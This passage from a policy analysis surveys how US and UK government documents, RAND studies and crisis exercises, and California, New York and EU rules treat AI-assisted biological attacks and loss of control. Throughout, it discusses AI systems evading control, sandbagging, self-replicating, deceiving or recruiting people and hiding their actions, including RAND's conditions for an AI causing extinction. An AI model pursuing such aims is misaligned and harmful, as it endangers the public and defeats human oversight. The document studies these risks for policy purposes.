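The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to lead voluntary tests of new models for "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy" and other risks. The institute was to test at least two models before their release to see whether they could speed up the development of biological weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the creation of "other models with such capabilities".

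That last phrase comes closer to joining the two risks than anything in Biden's order. "Such capabilities" refers to everything earlier in the list, so the testers would have to consider an AI system that builds another system able to help with biological weapons. The memorandum doesn't specify whether a person asked for the second system. "Malicious behavior" could also include a biological attack, but the memorandum lists that behavior separately from biological weapons and describes no such case.

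The memorandum also called for classified tests of "deliberate chemical and biological threats", a phrase that suggests a human attacker but does not strictly require one. It called for agencies to support screening of orders to cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. Such screening could work even if an AI system had placed the order. Because the threat tests were to be classified and the memorandum has a classified annex, readers cannot tell from the public text what US agencies have modelled.

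The US AI Safety Institute's guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), was narrower. NIST (2025), the standards agency that housed the institute, released a second draft on 15 January 2025. The draft reproduces the order's three-part definition, including evasion of control, but covers only the risk that people will deliberately misuse a model. A footnote excludes "accidental AI harms to public safety". An AI-initiated attack would not be deliberate misuse by a person, so it appears to fall outside the guidance even if the model met the definition in all three ways.

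There are sensible reasons for that scope. The U.S. AI Safety Institute argues that misuse risk depends partly on "malicious actors' motivations, resources, and constraints", and a developer can study those using knowledge of past attackers, but no comparable record exists for AI systems. The institute adds that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than anything about the model, which would also be true if the attacker were an AI.

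### The US since January 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the draft guidance came out, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The revocation ended the order's requirement to report tests for biological weapons and self-replication. In June the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name.

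The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept biology as a priority. It assigned the renamed centre to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. A separate section on biosecurity warned that AI could help malicious actors make harmful pathogens, and proposed stronger screening of DNA orders and customers. The plan also proposed research on interpretability and AI control, but mainly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Such research could still reduce the risk of loss of control.

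TIME reported in February 2026 that the US had declined to back the new edition of the International AI Safety Report. This is weak evidence of any disagreement about biology or loss of control, because the report's disclaimer meant that backing it would not have committed the US to its categories. But the best-known international account of both risks no longer has the support of the country where many leading AI developers are based.

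Federal oversight returned in a different form in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service says the order's cybersecurity provisions expand voluntary national security oversight for a new category of "covered frontier models", without licences or compulsory approval. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) stresses that the order relies on companies' willingness to take part. The firm also reports calls for Congress to put standards into law in areas including cyber and CBRN risks.

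The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could determine whether the auditors examine biological misuse, loss of control or both.

Congress has not passed a law on biological misuse or loss of control, though some states have acted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major federal proposals, all of which would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As described, the draft could cover harm from an AI-initiated biological attack without classifying the attack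 as misuse or loss of control.

### Who is responsible for each risk

The UK's current work and the US memorandum of 2024 are the fullest public accounts of how each government assigned these risks.

| | UK, 2025–2026 | US, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological misuse** | | |
| Owner | AI Security Institute | Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments |
| Test | Expert questions, laboratory plans, studies of novices | Voluntary tests before release; classified evaluations |
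| Safeguard | Attempts to break developers' refusals and filters | Guidance for developers; screening of DNA and cloud laboratory orders |
| **Loss of control** | | |
| Owner | AI Security Institute | Commerce Department |
| Test | Self-replication, sandbagging, simulated unsanctioned attacks | "System autonomy", within the voluntary tests |
| Safeguard | Attempts to defeat companies' internal monitors; funding for alignment research | Research on interpretability, robustness and reliability |

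In the UK, one institute is responsible for both biological misuse and loss of control, so it could study them together, though its tests still rely on developers' cooperation. The US divided work on biological risk among several departments. This brought in experts on weapons and laboratories but gave them no formal role in testing autonomous systems.

Both governments moved towards the language of security in 2025. When the UK renamed its institute, it stressed weapons and crime, but the institute continued to study loss of control, and by autumn 2026 it was investigating a real case of unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests. The US dropped its reporting requirement for both risks. The AI Action Plan still named biological weapons as a danger, but control became mainly a research subject, and the 2026 order turned to cybersecurity.

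The UK institute now has a method that could be used to study the two risks together. In its supply-chain simulations, researchers give a model an ordinary task and an opportunity to do harm, then observe whether it takes harmful steps that nobody requested. A biological version could use a simulated laboratory and harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. The institute's list of posts up to late November 2026 includes simulations of this kind for cyberattacks and for sabotage of AI safety research, but none for biology.

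## Official work that comes closest to modelling an attack by an AI on its own

UK and US policy documents mostly name the risks and assign people to test for them. A few other works also describe how a catastrophe involving AI might happen. They include a risk assessment required by the US Congress, studies and crisis exercises by the research institute RAND, and a paper by UK government scientists. Laws in California and New York and an EU code of practice define some of the same events. This section examines whether each of these traces a biological attack initiated by an AI from the system's own aim to the harm.

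### The US assessment of catastrophic risks

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of threats that could seriously set back human civilisation in the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the agency asked a research centre that RAND runs for the government for help. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examines six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The government sponsored the work, but the published results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy".

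Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that makes other hazards worse, because it has no physical effect of its own. People may use it to cause a catastrophe, or it may influence important systems in ways that conflict with human goals. The AI chapter gives examples of both for nuclear war and environmental damage, but for pandemics it gives examples only of people using AI.

| Hazard | People using AI | The AI system's own failure |
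|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Attackers learn how to compromise command systems; a state overrates its AI and strikes first | A system reports an attack that is not happening, or causes a launch nobody intended |
| Pandemics | More people gain the knowledge to create a dangerous pathogen | No example |
| Environmental damage | Companies use AI to find mining sites, whatever the damage | A system built to maximise farm output speeds up deforestation |

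In their passage on pandemics, Willis and colleagues warn that AI could make a deliberate, engineered pandemic more likely. Advanced research tools were once confined to institutions subject to oversight, but AI makes similar capabilities available to many more people. They add that an attacker would need the physical means to carry out an attack as well as the knowledge.

A footnote in the closing chapter repeats the division. According to the footnote, misalignment or overreliance on AI could make nuclear war more likely, and misalignment could lead an AI system to consume resources in a way that worsens climate change. For pandemics, the only risk listed is that AI could make states and non-state groups more capable of causing one.

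Willis and colleagues do not explain the difference. A plausible reason is that nuclear weapons already exist and armed forces might connect AI to the systems that launch them, so a single malfunction could launch them. Governments do not keep pathogens ready to launch in the same way, so a misaligned AI would first have to get a biological weapon made, which would take sustained planning.

The chapter does consider an AI that plans against people, under the heading of global human disempowerment. Willis and colleagues described the fear that a "supercapable" AI could have goals harmful to humans and take power and resources to achieve them. They found no compelling evidence that this could happen within 30 years. They also thought it unclear how a catastrophe would follow even if people did lose control, and asked "What actions would a supercapable AI need to take" to count as a global catastrophic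 risk. The chapter leaves that question open, though a threat model would answer it.

Willis and colleagues mark response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because they consider the possible pathways too uncertain to plan for. But their list for pandemics includes faster development of medical countermeasures, which would also apply to a biological attack by an AI acting on its own.

The assessment's 30-year judgement already looks dated. Willis and colleagues wrote that such scenarios remained "thought exercises", but agents have since acted on their own in a real case, the OpenAI incident of 2026, though it was not biological.

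### What an AI would need to cause extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, addresses part of the open question. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, wrote about it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He proposed the project himself and mentions no government client. RAND is a private non-profit, so the study is not an official position.

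Of these works, the study by Vermeer's team comes closest to modelling a biological attack initiated by an AI, because its pathogen scenario has an AI as the attacker. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, which a single convincing scenario would refute. They looked for one in nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

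Killing everyone would be extremely hard. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's roughly 8 billion people would leave about 800,000 survivors. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. For only 5,000 to survive, the pathogen would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million.

The team nevertheless judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle was that the AI would somehow have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team thought nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but the most powerful industrial greenhouse gases might not. They concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible for an AI to cause extinction, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident.

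According to Scientific American, an AI would need all four of these to succeed:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to support it

The first three roughly match the conditions for loss of control in the 2026 International AI Safety Report: a harmful propensity, an enabling environment and sufficient capabilities. The fourth is included because extinction would require the AI to keep killing after society had started to collapse. An attack that killed a million people would not require this, so the study's partial reassurance about extinction does not extend to smaller attacks.

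The study also starts after the AI has adopted its objective. Vermeer says it is plausible that someone could create an AI with all four attributes, "perhaps even unintentionally", but the team did not try to estimate how likely that was. Leaving out motives is defensible, because the physical limits on an attack are easier to study than the motives of a system that does not yet exist. But developers and governments still need to know about motives to decide which systems to watch and what to watch for.

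The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that it saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND had studied. Its main objection was that an AI could take control without killing everyone, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people, and led the country to surrender.

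The example fits only loosely, because Germany already had an army in the Netherlands that could take over. Even so, people may give up control long before an attacker could kill them all. The Observatory concludes that RAND left out much of the reason leading AI scientists worry about extinction.

In the comments below the reply, a reader defended the study by pointing out that RAND had deliberately limited it to methods that could cause extinction. This is a fair answer to the charge that the team overlooked loss of control. It is a less convincing defence of the headline finding because, as another commenter argued, a method that only weakens people's resistance could still lead to extinction later. The commenter added that an AI in control would have no need to hurry.

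The two sides also disagree about how much physical work an AI could get done. The reply quotes the RAND report as accepting that various human actors could plausibly carry out an attack with a new pathogen in the future. According to the report, an AI acting by itself would need capable robots to be widespread. The Observatory answers that the AI could hire or persuade people instead. Vermeer's third requirement already allows for human helpers, so the disagreement is partly about how many people would help without realising what they were doing, and neither side offers evidence on this.

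In October 2023, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, a paper by the UK Government Office for Science, found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI that was misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. Many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. According to the paper, AI could pose this threat only if it outpaced people's countermeasures, gained control over critical systems and avoided being switched off.

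Unlike RAND's studies, the paper came from inside government, but it is not official policy either, because it was an annex to the Bletchley Park discussion paper. Its conditions are general, and it does not explain how an AI would meet them with a particular weapon. A later briefing by the House of Lords Library, which serves the upper house of the UK Parliament, is slightly more specific. It reports that some experts see an existential risk if an AI took or was given control over systems such as weapons or finance.

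Thinking in terms of control over existing systems suits missiles or banks better than biology, because in most cases there is no finished biological weapon to take over. The equivalent in biology would be access to laboratories, their suppliers and the people who work there.

### Crisis exercises with officials

RAND has also run exercises in which players take the roles of senior US officials facing an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The scenario begins with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts systems around the world. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have no known motive, are spreading through the world's computer systems and have begun to take over factories.

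The exercise includes a rogue AI, which other scenarios lack, but has no biological element. Smith and colleagues reason that a rogue AI would act through computer systems, at least at first. That is a sensible place to start, although an agent that can run factories is no longer limited to digital harm. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government staff and the rest were analysts. RAND initiated the exercise and paid for it from its own income and gifts, so the officials' participation does not make it a government study.

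The players struggled most to work out who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to prepare for a wider conflict. If a rogue AI had launched it, they would want China's help to stop the agents spreading. Smith and colleagues found that the players could not easily pursue both responses at once. They asked for faster ways to trace an attack to its source and for a private channel to Beijing that the US could set up in advance.

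A biological attack would probably make this problem worse. Investigators would first have to establish whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and a government that had never considered an AI as the attacker might take longer to suspect one.

A second exercise in the same series does involve biology. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In the scenario, a virus that someone created with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The sessions centred on people misusing AI models.

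One question for the players was whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors. Concentrating on actors would do little about an AI system acting on its own. The players' highest priority was better surveillance and early warning of disease. One of RAND's two scenarios involves a rogue AI and the other involves a pathogen made with AI, but neither involves both.

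*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on another set of exercises, held for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and based them on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing a cybersecurity crisis in which criminals exploited FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing.

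All three sets of exercises give officials practice in making decisions during an AI crisis, but none is described as having an AI system start a biological attack. The closest fit may be planning for loss of control in general. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Like the UN panel's definition, this one is broad enough to include an attack started by an AI system that operators could still switch off.

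### Laws that cover an attack without describing one

The clearest official language on AI systems acting by themselves is in state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as a model materially contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far lower than the one in RAND's study, which was human extinction. The incident must also be one of the kinds listed in the table below.

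The European Union's closest equivalent is its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, and Bengio helped lead the work on safety. It is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | A model enables CBRN attacks or accidents, including by making them easier for malicious actors |
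| Unsupervised conduct | A model acts without meaningful human oversight and commits a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | No separate category |
| Loss of control | A model evades the control of its developer or user | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |

If an AI system launched a biological attack on its own and killed more than 50 people, the attack would most clearly fall under California's clause on unsupervised conduct. Deliberately killing people with a pathogen would be murder if a person did it, and the clause does not exclude biological methods. Intent could be hard to establish, because murder depends partly on a person's state of mind and the law does not explain how to judge an AI system's. The clause might also not apply if people had been supervising the system properly but missed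 what it was doing.

The weapons clause fits less clearly because, like the Seoul ministers' criterion, it requires the AI to assist someone. A court might still decide that an AI had assisted people it had recruited or deceived into doing the laboratory work. The third clause would apply if the system had escaped its developer's or user's control. California's law therefore probably covers the attack, but mainly through clauses that do not mention biology.

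The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, whether or not the model was assisting someone. Amendments in 2026 brought the state's definition into line with California's narrower one, so New York would also have to rely mainly on the clauses about unsupervised conduct and loss of control to cover an attack by an AI on its own.

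The EU code would also cover an attack that an AI initiated. Its weapons category mentions malicious actors only as an example, and the word "accidents" allows for harm that no one intended. The loss-of-control category lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible causes. A company could place the attack in either category or both, so the code is more flexible than the International AI Safety Report, which separates malicious use from malfunction.

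Including an event in a definition is much easier than modelling it. California can require a company to consider deaths caused by an unsupervised AI without knowing how the AI would obtain materials, whose help it would need or where someone could intervene. Those details determine which safeguards would work.

California's law and the EU code leave most of that analysis to the developers. The code goes further, asking companies that sign it to develop scenarios for each serious risk they identify and to model how the harm could happen. They send the results to the EU's AI Office and only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary. A company could therefore have modelled an AI-initiated biological attack and told a regulator about it without the public knowing.
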